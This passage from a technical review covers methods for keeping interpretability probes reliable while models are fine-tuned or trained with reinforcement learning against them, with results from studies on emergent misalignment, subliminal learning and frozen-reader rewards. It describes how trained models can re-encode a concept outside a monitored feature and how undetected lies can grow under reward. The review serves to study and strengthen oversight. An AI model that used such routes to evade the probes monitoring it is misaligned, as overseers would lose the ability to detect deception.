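To choose the features, they used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites an activation as a combination of many features, few of them active at once. They looked for features at layer 20 (of 32) whose activity had changed during the bad training. They kept those that made the base model misbehave when pushed one way and repaired the misaligned model when pushed the other way. Then they fine-tuned the base model again with the penalty

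$$\lambda\sum_{k=1}^{20}\max\big(0,\ \sigma_k\,(z_k^{\theta} - z_k^{0})\big)^2,$$

averaged over the tokens of the training answers. Here $z_k$ is the activity of feature $k$, and $\sigma_k$ is $+1$ or $-1$ depending on which direction goes with misalignment. Changes in the other direction are free.

At $\lambda = 1{,}000$, misaligned answers fell from 40% to 21%. At $\lambda = 100{,}000$, they fell to 2.8%, but 12% of answers became incoherent. Freezing the layers after the penalized one reduced misalignment to 3% and kept incoherence near its usual level. The model still learned to give bad financial advice, as intended. Penalizing random features instead had little effect.

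Those results come from a single pass through the training data. When Ustaomeroglu and Qu trained for longer, misalignment gradually returned, even under strong penalties. They considered three explanations:

- The features might have changed their meaning. The autoencoder still reconstructed the activations well, which counts mildly against this.
- The later layers might have learned to work around the penalty. But misalignment also returned when those layers were frozen.
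- The earlier layers might have found other directions at layer 20 that do the same work.

The last explanation fits best. When the researchers replaced the layer-20 activation at each generated token with the base model's, the misalignment disappeared. They also searched again and found new features at that layer that could control the behaviour, and blocking these as well kept misalignment lower in long runs.

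The penalty delayed the misalignment, though it presumably kept restraining the 20 features it covered. A monitor that read only those features would probably have missed the misalignment when it returned. This is the best evidence that an internal anchor can keep a readout steady while other parts of the network take over the concept's function.

### Holding one trait within a band

The other 2026 study, *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (Liu, Dong and colleagues), compares a penalty on a single concept with KL penalties of increasing strength. It examines subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from data that seems unrelated to that trait. The researchers gave a teacher model a system prompt that made it express a love of owls, or behave maliciously, and had it write sequences of numbers. They then fine-tuned a student on the sequences, starting from the same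 model as the teacher. Although the sequences contained no mention of owls, the student often began to name the owl as its favourite animal.

To track the trait, Liu and colleagues wrote questions with fixed candidate answers, some expressing the trait and some neutral. They measured how the base model's probabilities for these answers changed between biased and neutral system prompts, and condensed the main pattern into a list of weights $w$. The trait coordinate is

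$$\delta c(\theta) = w\cdot(\ell_\theta - \ell_{\theta_0}),$$

where $\ell$ lists the model's average log probability per token for each candidate answer, with no special system prompt. The penalty is zero inside a band of half-width $\tau$:

$$\lambda\Big[\max(0,\ \delta c - \tau)^2 + \max(0,\ -\tau - \delta c)^2\Big].$$

They set $\tau$ to one standard error of the base model's variation across questions and $\lambda$ to 0.05, and checked the coordinate every five updates.

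Their comparison with KL used Qwen2.5-7B and a malicious teacher. Its columns give the share of the student's answers that a judge model called misaligned, with the standard deviation across three training runs, and the student's accuracy on the number sequences:

| Training | Misaligned answers | Standard deviation | Task accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No anchor | 29.55% | 2.44 | 99.87% |
| Trait band | 6.45% | 5.25 | 99.88% |
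| KL, weight 0.5 | 26.29% | 1.08 | 99.16% |
| KL, weight 1 | 20.06% | 3.75 | 96.36% |
| KL, weight 1.5 | 13.58% | 3.89 | 93.38% |
| KL, weight 2 | 9.87% | 5.24 | 91.11% |
| KL, weight 5 | 3.57% | 3.19 | 87.55% |

Only the strongest KL penalty had a lower average misaligned share than the band, and it lowered accuracy by 12.3 points. With three runs per setting, the misaligned shares for the band and for KL at weight 2 are too variable to tell apart, but the 8.8-point difference in accuracy is clear. However, the task was to reproduce the teacher's numbers, and a penalty for departing from the base model interferes with that, so accuracy here is weak evidence about general ability.

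The band also made the animal preferences more consistent between runs. It reduced the share of answers in which Qwen students named the owl from 30.7% to 1.7%, and the standard deviation from 15.7 points to 0.1. It was less effective for dogs, where the share fell from 28.9% to 13.6%, compared with 10.3% in the base model. On Llama-3.1-8B, the band lowered accuracy by 3.5 to 4.3 points for every animal, even though four of the five preferences had hardly transferred without it.

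The controls make it harder to credit the concept direction for the change in behaviour. In a separate set of owl runs, Liu and colleagues also tried a random direction perpendicular to the trait, and a direction built after shuffling the animal labels:

| Penalized direction | Drift in the owl coordinate | Owl preference |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.32 | 15.4% |
| Owl | 0.01 | 2.0% |
| Perpendicular | 3.85 | 13.0% |
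| Shuffled labels | 1.91 | 2.6% |

Shuffled labels reduced the preference almost as much as the real ones, but the owl coordinate still drifted. One possible reason is that any penalty on answers about animals makes it harder for the model to acquire a favourite. More reassuringly, when the researchers penalized the coordinate from one set of questions, the coordinates from two differently worded sets also stayed fairly close to zero, so the model hadn't simply learned to pass one test.

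Even so, constraining the coordinate didn't fully preserve the model's behaviour. In the malicious runs, the coordinate's average drift was 0.00, yet 6.45% of answers were misaligned, compared with none from the base model. Liu and colleagues leave open whether longer training would move a model outside the band, or whether a model would learn to get around the constraint if training rewarded it for doing so.

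The coordinate is computed from answer probabilities rather than hidden activations, so this anchor is closer to a KL penalty limited to one concept. It wouldn't prevent compensated re-encoding at a probe's layer, but it does show that anchoring a single concept can avoid much of the downside of constraining every output.

### Harmless and harmful changes

Penalizing all movement of an activation is wasteful if some of that movement doesn't matter. Grant and colleagues, whose flat-direction example appeared earlier, work out which changes matter while addressing a different problem. To find out what an activation encodes, researchers often copy part of it from one run of a frozen model into another, which may create an activation that the model would never produce by itself.

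Grant and colleagues call such a divergence harmless to a claim about a computation $\psi$ if it lies in the behavioural null-space, the set of shifts $v$ for which

$$\psi(x + v) = \psi(x)\quad\text{for every } x \text{ in } X,$$

where $X$ is the set of activations under study. Whether a shift is harmless depends on the claim, since one that changes no output can still ruin a probe's score.

A divergence is called pernicious if it activates a pathway that natural activations never use. In one small network, adding the average difference between two classes to an activation from the second class made the network choose the first class, but in one of two cases it did so through a unit that was inactive for every natural example. An attached probe score similarly pushes activations along a direction that separates two groups, so it could activate similar pathways.

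Some of these changes stay dormant. When the researchers added a context input to the network, the shifted activation gave the expected class as long as that input was below 0.75. Between 0.75 and 1, it gave a third class, which no natural activation would have produced there. A predictive loss computed only on contexts below 0.75 would have missed the change. Similarly, if a model's anchor texts are all harmless chats, the loss could miss changes that only affect the model's behavior in other contexts.

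Their remedy, the counterfactual latent loss, pulls the altered activation $\hat h$ toward $h_{CL}$, the average of natural activations that have the intended values of the relevant concepts:

$$\mathcal{L}_{CL} = \tfrac12\big\|\hat h - h_{CL}\big\|^2 - \tfrac12\,\frac{\hat h\cdot h_{CL}}{\|\hat h\|\,\|h_{CL}\|}.$$

In a 7-billion-parameter language model, a small weight on this loss brought the altered activations closer to natural ones without making the intervention less accurate. A second version applies the loss only to the directions that carry the concepts. On synthetic data, this version cut the distance between the altered and natural distributions from 0.032 to 0.007, and the interventions transferred better to classes left out of the fitting.

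In these experiments the model stayed frozen and the loss trained only the method for locating concepts. If the loss were used as an anchor during reinforcement learning, it would pull the activation on each dishonest answer toward the base model's average for dishonest answers. This would prevent the activations for honest and dishonest answers from swapping. But the developer would need to know which answers were dishonest, and could use those labels to reward honesty without a probe.

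### Keeping both the place and the role

An activation penalty fixes where a concept is stored, and a predictive loss protects its use. The two-weight network shows what happens when a reward attacks both. Let the reward pay $\alpha u$ for a larger activation and charge $\tfrac{\kappa}{2}(uv)^2$ for using it in the output. The activation penalty is $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}(u-1)^2$ and the predictive loss is $\tfrac{\gamma}{2}(uv-1)^2$. With both in place, training settles at

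$$u = 1 + \frac{\alpha}{\lambda}, \qquad uv = \frac{\gamma}{\gamma + \kappa}.$$

For $\alpha = \lambda = \gamma = 1$ and $\kappa = 0.25$, the results are:

| Anchor | Activation $u$ | Output $uv$ |
|---|---|---|
| Activation penalty | 2 | 0 |
| Predictive loss | grows without limit | 0.8 |
| Both | 2 | 0.8 |

With the activation penalty alone, a probe that reads $u$ stays close to its old value, but the output stops depending on $u$. The predictive loss alone preserves the output, but the probe fails. Here, using both keeps the probe working and the output dependent on $u$, and neither anchor weakens the other.

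A real network can store a concept in more than one place. With a second activation $u'$ and its own later weight $v'$, the output is $uv + u'v'$. The predictive loss constrains only the sum, so the second path can take over producing the output while the penalty preserves an unused $u$, much as new features took over in the long runs of Ustaomeroglu and Qu. Penalizing $u'$ as well makes this harder, but a large $v'$ can amplify even a tiny $u'$.

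Neither 2026 study tested the combination. Both trained with next-token loss alongside their penalties, but on the data that taught the unwanted trait, so the loss contributed to the drift instead of anchoring against it. A proper test would add a pretraining mix to an activation penalty under an attached score, then repeat the earlier test of removing the concept's direction. Checking the original probe's AUROC wouldn't be enough, because the probe could still score well on a leftover representation that the model no longer uses.

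A developer could block the second path by heavily penalizing changes to the whole activation and freezing every later layer. On the texts the penalty covers, this would preserve both where the concept is represented and how later layers use it, but it would leave almost nothing for reinforcement learning to change.

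## Keeping the reward's gradient out of the representation

A strong enough penalty holds a representation still, but it also leaves the model little room to learn. Developers can avoid much of this trade-off by using the reward to train only weights that don't affect the representation the probe reads. In the earlier one-dimensional sketch, where the representation settles at $x = g/(\beta k)$, a penalty reduces $x$ by making $\beta k$ large. Separating the weights is the limiting case of an anchor, because it makes the push $g$ zero and therefore $x$ zero.

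### Reading with a frozen copy

The simplest way to do this is a frozen reader, an unchanging copy of the base model. The model in training writes an answer, the copy reads it, and the probe scores the copy's activations. If $s_0(\tau)$ is the score of a text $\tau$, the gradient of the expected reward is

$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}\big[s_0(\tau)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(\tau)\big].$$

A frozen reader removes the part of the gradient that changes how a fixed text is read, as does detaching the score. But an ordinary detached score still comes from the model being trained, so the score of the same text can change between updates. With a frozen reader, a lie that scores −1 in the first update still scores −1 in the last. This fixed reward for each answer also satisfies the condition under which a KL penalty limits how far the answers can change.

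Freezing only the probe doesn't keep the reward's gradient out of the representation. In the frozen-probe runs of *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, Llama's activations were already shifting across the probe's boundary in the first five updates.

A frozen reader can still make mistakes, and because it never changes, training can find them at any point in the run. In the experiments of Fel and colleagues, for example, long moralising answers scored as harmless.

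### Rewarding corrections of false claims

Prasad and colleagues used a frozen reader to reduce false claims in long factual answers by Gemma-3-12B-IT, an open model from Google. Checking every claim by web search during training would have been expensive, so they checked claims in advance. Gemma answered about 21,000 questions several times each, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger model with web search, checked about 5 million names, dates and other claims in the answers. Gemini labeled 23% of the claims unsupported.

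They then fitted four probes to the original Gemma's activations. These were small attention networks instead of linear probes, because judging a claim requires its context. Training used them as follows:

1. The model in training writes a long answer.
2. One probe finds the individual claims and another estimates whether each is false.
3. For each flagged claim, the model decides in a separate context whether to maintain, retract or correct it, and writes a short passage doing so.
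4. The frozen copy reads this passage. A third probe scores corrections and a fourth scores retractions.
5. The frozen copy also judges in words whether the passage is legible and specific. These judgements and the probe's score together determine the reward.

Training lasted 360 updates. Prasad and colleagues then tested the model on 999 new questions with the probes still running and the corrections inserted into the answers. For each flagged claim, the model wrote 32 passages and the probes helped choose one. Hallucinations fell by 58%, which they divide into three parts:

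| Source of the reduction | Percentage points |
|---|---|
| The model makes fewer false claims by itself | 10 |
| Inserted corrections make the rest of the answer more accurate | 35 |
| Corrections and retractions deal with individual false claims | 13 |

Only the first part remains when the model runs without the probes. The untrained model, with the same probes and inserted corrections, already achieved a reduction of about 31%, so much of the headline reduction comes from using the probes at test time rather than from reinforcement learning.

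The 10-point improvement doesn't seem to come from making fewer claims. Without inserted corrections, the trained model made 63.4 checkable claims per answer, compared with 63.6 before training. Scores on ten standard benchmarks stayed within about one point, except for a two-point drop on MMLU, a general-knowledge test. One weakness is that Gemini both labelled the data for the probes and graded the final answers, so a mistake the probes had learned from Gemini could count as a success. Prasad and colleagues checked for this by auditing labels by hand.

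The method was also cheap. Computing rewards for the first 300 updates cost an estimated $3,800, compared with $344,000 if Gemini had checked everything.

### Did the probes still work on the trained model?

At test time, the probes read the trained model's own activations. With corrections left out of the answers, 88% of the claims the probes flagged were false, and the probes caught 61% of all false claims. These figures alone don't show whether training had made the probes less accurate. The reward also didn't depend on these two probes' scores, so training put little pressure on the model to evade them.

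The probes that supplied the reward provide a better test. Prasad and colleagues used them to choose among 32 passages, once with activations from the original model and once with activations from the trained one. The shares of successful corrections and retractions were almost the same both times. This suggests that the probes still ranked the passages correctly, although the comparison used a single seed and didn't measure AUROC on a fixed set of texts.

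In *Features as Rewards*, the reward came from a frozen copy of the model, so changing the trained model's representation did not in itself increase the reward. The experiment therefore can't really support the conclusion in Goodfire's summary that changing behaviour turned out to be far easier than changing representations. It does show that the probes were still usable after 360 updates of this training, and that the model improved its corrections without simply finding text that fooled the probes.

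Prasad and colleagues also used a KL penalty, with the plain log ratio in the reward and a weight of 0.02. They replaced the reference model with the current one every 192 updates, which happened once during the run. Rewards ranged from −0.2 to 0.95, so by the earlier formula the odds of one passage against another could grow by a factor of about $e^{57}$ even before the reset. The penalty therefore set practically no limit on the final answers, though it may have slowed the changes. The main comparisons don't vary the penalty or let gradients through the probes, so they can't show how much the penalty or blocking the gradients helped to keep the probes working.

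A frozen reader fixes only the reward's readout. The trained model's activations can still drift, which matters if a developer wants to monitor that model with the old probe. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) measured this drift in models trained on an ordinary reward for checkable answers, which can teach a model to bluff. A probe fitted to one base model separated problems with derivable answers from those without with 99% accuracy, and a score above zero meant "derivable". In the ten runs from that model that collapsed, derivable problems averaged between +22 and +27 after training, and underivable ones between +2 and +13. The probe still ranked the two groups correctly, but both averages were now above the cut-off. On harder problems, where the probe had started at about 90% accuracy, its AUROC in the collapsed runs was 0.90 to 0.95.

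### Beliefs and desires

In February 2026, Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of brain-like AI, gave a more general argument for separation. Byrnes accepts the usual warning that training a model against an interpretability tool teaches the model to evade the tool. But the human brain seems to use similar training. People feel bad when they believe a friend is suffering, even if the friend is far away. The brain's reward must therefore depend on a belief, which is a pattern of activity in a learned model of the world.

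Byrnes's explanation is that the brain stores beliefs and desires in different places and updates them in different ways. In a simple version, activations $b$ represent a belief or a plan, and learned weights $v$ give its desirability, $v \cdot b$. A probe computes the score $w \cdot b$ from the same activations, and this score helps set the reward. Prediction errors change the weights that produce $b$, while the reward changes only $v$.

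The reward therefore depends on the beliefs, but its gradient doesn't update them, and no gradient directly undermines the probe. For example, wanting a sick friend to be well doesn't make the belief "my friend is well" any better at predicting what the doctor will say.

Byrnes cautions that indirect routes remain and that human social instincts are less reliable than this picture suggests. Some people find innate social reactions, such as the arousal from eye contact, so strong that they learn from childhood to avoid triggering them. They still understand that someone is angry, but the belief no longer sets off the automatic reaction. In an AI, the equivalent would be an accurate representation that the probe no longer picks up.

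A few days later, Byrnes added that reward can reinforce a plan that happens to score well. Suppose an AI can already think of two deceptive plans, one that sets off the probe and one that doesn't. If the AI tries the second plan by chance, the reward makes that plan more likely, even though no gradient created it. The AI may also reach the second plan gradually, through plans that only partly evade the probe.

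How much this matters depends on how much reward deception earns. Suppose that before RL, 50% of a model's answers are honest, 49.9% are lies that the probe catches, and 0.1% are lies that the probe misses. Passing the probe earns a reward of 1, and the KL penalty has $\beta = 0.1$. At the optimum, missed lies rise only to 0.2% of answers, because honest answers earn the same reward. If every lie earns an extra 0.5 on the task, missed lies rise to 23%. The probe still gives every text the same score as before, so tests for readout drift would not detect the increase.

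The main qualification here is that language models lack the separation, because the same weights produce their activations and their text. Byrnes therefore presents the argument as a reason to study systems with separate beliefs and desires, and thinks the approach may not work even for these.

Byrnes had proposed a stronger use of the same idea in 2023. An AI with a learned world model would first acquire the concept of human flourishing from ordinary data. Developers would find the activations for this concept, perhaps by recording the AI's activations when someone in a video says "human flourishing", and use interpretability tools to check that they represented more than the sound of the phrase. They would then edit the AI's desires to give this concept a very high value and everything else none. The AI would judge each plan by how strongly the plan activated the concept.

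Byrnes called this the least bad plan available at the time, but didn't predict it would succeed. An AI that valued only human flourishing might fail to do useful things like recharge its batteries. If it learned to value such things for their usefulness, it might later pursue them at the expense of flourishing. It shouldn't want to deceive itself about how well people are doing, because it would judge a plan to do so by its current values. One commenter replied that people deceive themselves in this way all the time.

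### Agents that learn a world model by prediction

Some game-playing agents already have much of the separation that Byrnes describes. The agents in the Dreamer series learn a world model, which is a network that predicts what an agent will observe after each action. They then practise by choosing actions in sequences that the model generates.

*Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models* (Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2020) trained DreamerV2's world model to reconstruct screen images and to predict its own next state and the reward. A separate actor network chose the actions, and a critic network estimated future reward. The world model stayed fixed while the actor and critic learned, so their gradients didn't affect its representations.

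The reward still had some influence on the representation, because the world model learned to predict it. But overestimating the reward increases the model's loss, as when the game gives 1 point and the model predicts 5. Training therefore doesn't push the representation to make states look more rewarding than they are.

Hafner and colleagues also tested how much this influence mattered. They scored the agent on 55 Atari games as a fraction of the human world record, capped at 1 for each game. The average was 0.25 for the full agent, 0.24 when they blocked the reward predictor's gradients from the representation, and 0.01 when they blocked the gradients from the images. The useful representations came almost entirely from predicting images, and keeping the reward's gradients out of them lowered the score only slightly.

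For tasks such as controlling a simulated robot, the actor was trained by passing gradients back through the fixed world model. If the reward were a concept score, this method would leave the concept intact, but the gradients would point the actor precisely toward states that the probe misjudges, and it would probably find them faster than by trial and error.

The later Dreamer agents differ in which predictions shape the representation. In DreamerV3, predictions of both reward and future value do. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) found on 14 tasks that DreamerV3's performance still depended mainly on reconstructing its inputs.

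Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, made the separation stricter for Dreamer 4. They first trained a transformer to predict video, then trained it to predict actions and rewards too, keeping the video loss to preserve what it had learned. During reinforcement learning, they froze the transformer and trained only small networks on top of it, with a KL penalty to keep the policy close to the earlier one. Obtaining diamonds in Minecraft takes more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions, and Dreamer 4 was the first agent to do it after learning only from recorded play.

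They report that training the whole transformer on the reward brought small additional benefits. But they then had to keep using the losses for predicting video, actions and rewards, so that the transformer could still make these predictions. These losses were unnecessary during reinforcement learning when the reward's gradient was kept out of the transformer.

MuZero takes the opposite approach. In *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) trained all of its weights together to predict the reward, the future value and the moves that its search would choose. Its hidden state doesn't have to match anything in the game. MuZero still matched AlphaZero, a superhuman program, at Go, chess and shogi, even though only AlphaZero knew the rules. *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (2020)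 reports that adding a loss for predicting observations made MuZero's model slightly more accurate but hardly changed its behaviour.

An agent can play very well with a representation that doesn't describe the world, but such a representation is a poor place to keep a concept. MuZero's training encourages it to represent something only while that helps predict rewards, values or moves, and the values and moves change as the agent improves. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) found that the model's value predictions became less accurate the more a policy differed from the one that had collected the training data. This did less harm in practice because MuZero's learned policy steers the search toward actions for which the model is more accurate. A KL penalty might help a frozen probe in a similar way, by keeping the model's answers close to the kind of text on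 which the developer fitted the probe.

He and colleagues studied only MuZero, so their result doesn't show that Dreamer's models hold up better on unfamiliar behaviour.

### Routing gradients inside one network

A developer could try to create a similar division within a language model. *Gradient Routing* (2024) introduces a method that multiplies gradients by masks during training. A mask of 1 lets a gradient through, and 0 blocks it. The masks depend on the data, so the developer can choose which examples train which part of the network.

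A commenter on Byrnes's argument suggested using this method to send rewards from interpretability tools only to the parameters responsible for desires. The commenter pointed out that it isn't clear whether such parameters exist, or whether developers could create them without making the model less capable.

A crude version needs no such parameters. Suppose the probe reads layer 20 of a 40-layer model. The developer blocks the reward's gradient from the first 20 layers and lets next-token prediction train all 40. For a fixed text, the activation at layer 20 depends only on the first 20 layers, so the reward can't change it directly.

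Even when its gradient is blocked, the reward can still change the representation indirectly. The gradient from next-token prediction reaches the early layers through the later ones, which the reward has altered. In the earlier two-weight network, with activation $u$ and output $uv$, suppose the reward trains only $v$ and prediction trains only $u$. If the reward halves $v$, training on the predictive loss doubles $u$, which restores the output to 1. The reading of a probe on $u$ therefore changes, even though no reward gradient reached $u$. DreamerV2 avoids this because its actor and its image predictor are separate networks. In a language model, freezing the first 20 layers would prevent it, but those layers could then learn nothing new.

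As with an activation penalty, the later layers could stop using the representation that the probe reads. Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* describes a similar problem with removing part of a gradient. If a model trains on mathematics written in pirate speech and developers remove the pirate directions from each update, the model still learns to talk like a pirate in some other way.

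### Stale concepts

A frozen reader can't learn new facts along with the model in training. Suppose the model learns that regulators have approved a drug, but the frozen copy's data ends before the approval. The copy may treat a true statement about the drug as false, and the reward would then discourage the model from making it. This was a small problem for Prasad and colleagues, whose short training run taught corrections instead of new facts. It would be more serious in a long training run that taught the model much more than its reader knew.

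The developer could periodically replace the reader with a copy of the trained model and fit a new probe. But as with resetting the reference in a KL penalty, each new reader would include whatever drift had built up since the last one.

A world model that keeps learning can follow new facts, but prediction may also change the concept. Byrnes raises this problem for the concept of human flourishing, a loose bundle of associations that may no longer fit together as the AI learns more or considers stranger plans. The AI would then settle what it cares about in its own way, and Byrnes's plan gives developers no control over the result. Goodfire likewise lists changes in the meaning of a model's components during training as an unsolved problem, because they can make interpretability tools out of date.

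The reward can also affect the world model's representation without sending it any gradient, by changing the data it trains on. DreamerV2's world model learns from a growing record of the agent's own play, so if the policy avoids part of a game, the world model trains less on predicting that part. Similarly, a language model that has stopped lying no longer produces examples of its own lies, so if it learns mainly from its own text, its representation of them may weaken.

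A concept can also matter a lot to the task but very little to prediction. DreamerV2 did unusually badly at Video Pinball, and Hafner and colleagues suspect this is because the ball fills only one pixel. A model can reconstruct almost the whole screen correctly without representing the ball. Honesty could have the same problem if representing it barely reduces the predictive loss, as with truth in the earlier toy language.

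In such cases, gradients from predicting the reward can supply what the main predictive loss misses. *Dreamer-CDP* (2026) describes an agent that predicts its own internal representations instead of reconstructing images. Blocking the reward predictor's gradients lowered the agent's score on Crafter, a survival game, from 16.2% to 12.7%, a much larger relative drop than in DreamerV2. For a language model, adding more text about lies and liars to the pretraining mix, as suggested earlier, might supply what the predictive loss misses about honesty.

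## What anchors cost in capability

Every anchor restricts what a model can learn, and some restrict it so much that the training is hardly worth doing. A developer choosing between anchors needs to know how much each one reduces capability relative to the drift it prevents.

### Four costs and how to measure them

First, an anchor lowers the reward that the model reaches by the end of training. In the earlier example, the base model gives one answer 1% of the time, and that answer's reward is 1 higher than any other's. With a KL penalty of weight 0.2, training settles at giving that answer 60% of the time, so the model's average reward is 0.40 lower than it could be. To measure this reduction, a developer has to train with and without the anchor until both scores stop rising.

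An anchor can also slow learning without lowering the final score. The number of updates the model needs to reach a given score measures this slowdown. If the runs with and without the anchor both stop early, a lower score with the anchor could mean that it slows learning, lowers the score the model would eventually reach, or both.

Extra computation and memory are easier to measure, in GPU-hours and gigabytes.

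Finally, an anchor can undo useful changes along with harmful ones, as the strongest KL penalty did in Elcock and colleagues' experiments. To detect this, a developer has to test many abilities and count the improvements and declines separately, because an average change near zero can hide both.

To compare two anchors' effects on capability fairly, we need models with equal task gain. This means training with several coefficients for each anchor, finding the settings at which the models have learned the task equally well, and comparing what else changed. Using the same coefficient for both anchors tells us little, because a KL coefficient multiplies nats and an activation penalty's coefficient multiplies squared distance. Using the settings their developers chose isn't fair either, because an anchor can preserve more old abilities just by preventing the model from learning the task.

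### Tasks that an anchor blocks

Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, ran the most useful head-to-head comparison. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on insecure code or on subtly harmful legal, medical or security advice. Without an anchor, the model then gave misaligned answers to between 4% and 26% of unrelated questions. They tried three kinds of anchor:

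- a KL penalty toward the original model, computed on the fine-tuning examples themselves
- the squared distance between new and old activations at every fifth layer, following Mukhoti and colleagues
- harmless instruction-following examples mixed into the training data, usually 5% extra

In one version of the third anchor, they chose answers that several deliberately misaligned models predicted much worse than the aligned model did, then discarded refusals, which had made the trained model less coherent. This resembles the earlier suggestion of choosing a pretraining mix that a model predicts better if it has the concept.

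At the chosen weight of 0.1, the KL penalty cut misaligned answers on unrelated questions to about 2% or less. But the model also learned much less from the fine-tuning data. After training on legal advice, it gave harmful legal answers 9% of the time, compared with 23% without the penalty. Here, that rate measures how well the model learned a narrow task, even though harmful legal advice is undesirable.

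Their sweep over coefficients makes a comparison at equal task gain possible. For each dataset, the table uses the KL weight (0.01 or 0.03) at which the model learned the narrow task about as well as it did with the selected data. The learning scores match to within 1.6 points. The figures are misaligned answers to unrelated questions:

| Fine-tuned on | No anchor | KL penalty | 5% selected data |
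|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 4.0% | 1.1% | 0.3% |
| Legal advice | 25.3% | 23.5% | 0.8% |
| Medical advice | 19.8% | 10.3% | 1.5% |
| Security advice | 26.3% | 19.6% | 1.3% |

When the models had learned the same amount, the KL penalty did little to reduce the problem in two of the four cases, while the selected data nearly eliminated it in all four. But the KL penalty kept answers more coherent. After medical training, 3% of answers were incoherent with the penalty, compared with 11% with the selected data.

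The gap probably arose because this KL penalty opposed changes on the examples the model was supposed to learn, while the mixed-in data did not. InstructGPT's developers found a similar contrast between strengthening the KL penalty and mixing in pretraining data. Each figure comes from a single run, though. On the larger Qwen2.5-32B, mixing in 5% selected data worked no better than random harmless data for legal and security advice, but at 20% the selected data did better on all four datasets.

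The activation penalty had almost no effect on either measure at any weight from 0.01 to 1. It was apparently too weak to restrain the model, so we can't tell from its task scores how a stronger penalty would affect capability.

Kaczér and colleagues also built a task that should be hard for an anchored model, in which arithmetic symbols change their meaning. In one version, plus means multiply and times means add, so 4 + 2 is 8. With ordinary fine-tuning, the model got between 30% and 38% of the altered problems right. With the KL penalty, it scored 0% or 1%, the same as before training. On problems with the usual meanings, the penalty raised the score from 37% to 48%.

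The penalty also did not stop the model from learning a more realistic task, answering questions about passages in Faroese, a language with about 70,000 speakers. The model scored 0% before training, 42% after ordinary fine-tuning and 45% with the penalty. The answers are extracts from the passage, so the original model likely already gave them a fair amount of probability, whereas it would have given almost none to 4 + 2 = 8.

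Even so, a weight of 0.1 shouldn't have blocked the altered arithmetic completely. Suppose the original model gives the new answer a probability of one in a million, and the program averages both losses over tokens in the same way. Training should then settle at a probability of about 69% or 91% for that answer, depending on the direction of the divergence. The penalty was probably stronger than a weight of 0.1 would make it, perhaps because of how the program added up the losses over tokens.

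In reinforcement learning, the same kinds of anchor had these effects on school mathematics, for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct trained with GRPO:

| Training | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 66.3% |
| GRPO without an anchor | 90.7% |
| KL weight 0.1 | 87.7% |
| KL weight 0.3 | 78.3% |
| KL weight 1 | 61.3% |
| 5% harmless data | 91.3% |
| 20% harmless data | 93.7% |

These scores are averages over three seeds on 100 problems, so differences of a few points may be noise. The drop at higher KL weights is much too large to be noise. All runs made one pass through 1,000 problems, so the KL penalty may have lowered the score the model could eventually reach or only slowed its learning. The table shows only the effect on capability, because Kaczér and colleagues didn't measure what each anchor preserved in these runs.

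### A KL penalty on separate text

A KL penalty can leave out the text the model is learning from. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to predict whether a given edit to a prompt would change its own answer. The training target was a single "Yes" or "No" in a follow-up turn. Ordinary fine-tuning on such short answers damaged the model's ability to reason at length before answering.

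In one variant, Karvonen and colleagues added a KL penalty toward the base model on ordinary chats, for only 1% of the training samples. The model kept its reasoning ability. On the part of each held-out transcript before the follow-up question, its divergence from the base model was 0.03, which they compare to the effect of storing each weight in 4 bits instead of 16. The penalty didn't improve the model's predictions about itself, and they don't report that it made those predictions worse.

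So a very small amount of anchoring can preserve a general ability when the anchor and the task use different text. But this result comes from supervised training on a narrow format. Reinforcement learning on long answers changes far more of what the model writes, and 1% may not be enough there. The low divergence also applies only to the text before the question. The penalty did not constrain the model in the follow-up turn, so it would do little to protect a probe that uses the answer to that question.

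### Why reasoning models often drop the penalty

Many developers of reasoning models have decided against using a KL penalty. The best-known example is *DAPO* (2025), a training recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University. *DAPO* argues that the penalty is unnecessary because a model learning to write long chains of thought has to move far from its starting point. It also rewards only correct final answers, which a program can check, so there is less need for a penalty to keep the model from exploiting errors in a learned reward model.

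Their recipe raised Qwen2.5-32B's score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, to 50%, compared with 30% for plain GRPO. But their ablation doesn't test the KL penalty, so their case for dropping it rests on argument alone. The ablation adds five other changes one after another, such as skipping problems that the model always or never solves, and these account for the whole 20-point gain.

*UloRL* (2025), which trains models to write very long outputs, follows *DAPO* in removing the KL term. *An Iterative Test-and-Repair Framework for Competitive Code Generation* (2026) uses *DAPO* for all three of its reinforcement learning stages, again without a KL term.

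ProRL, a 2025 method for unusually long runs, keeps the KL penalty and uses the reference resets described earlier. Without the resets, the penalty would stall training after a few hundred updates, according to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*. *Scaling Up RL*, NVIDIA's report on prolonged training, defends keeping the penalty because the case for removing it applies mainly to models that have had no supervised fine-tuning. NVIDIA's researchers started from a 1.5-billion-parameter model that could already reason at length, so it had more ability to lose.

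They also wanted to prevent entropy collapse, in which the model concentrates on a few ways of answering and stops exploring. In their ablation, GRPO without a KL penalty collapsed early. A penalty with weight 0.0001 reduced the problem, as did *DAPO*'s looser limit on raising the probability of unlikely tokens. They used both in the final run.

A penalty with a weight of 0.0001 barely reduces the reward. If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the earlier formula for GRPO's estimate in the loss implies that the penalty leaves at most about one wrong answer in 10,000 at the optimum. It is surprising that such a small term could stall training. One possible reason is that its gradient on each token is proportional to $\pi_0/\pi - 1$, where $\pi_0$ and $\pi$ are the token's probabilities under the reference model and the trained model. If the trained model samples a token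 that is 100,000 times more likely under the reference model than under the trained one, the coefficient is about 10 even after multiplying by 0.0001, while the coefficients from the reward are usually around 1.

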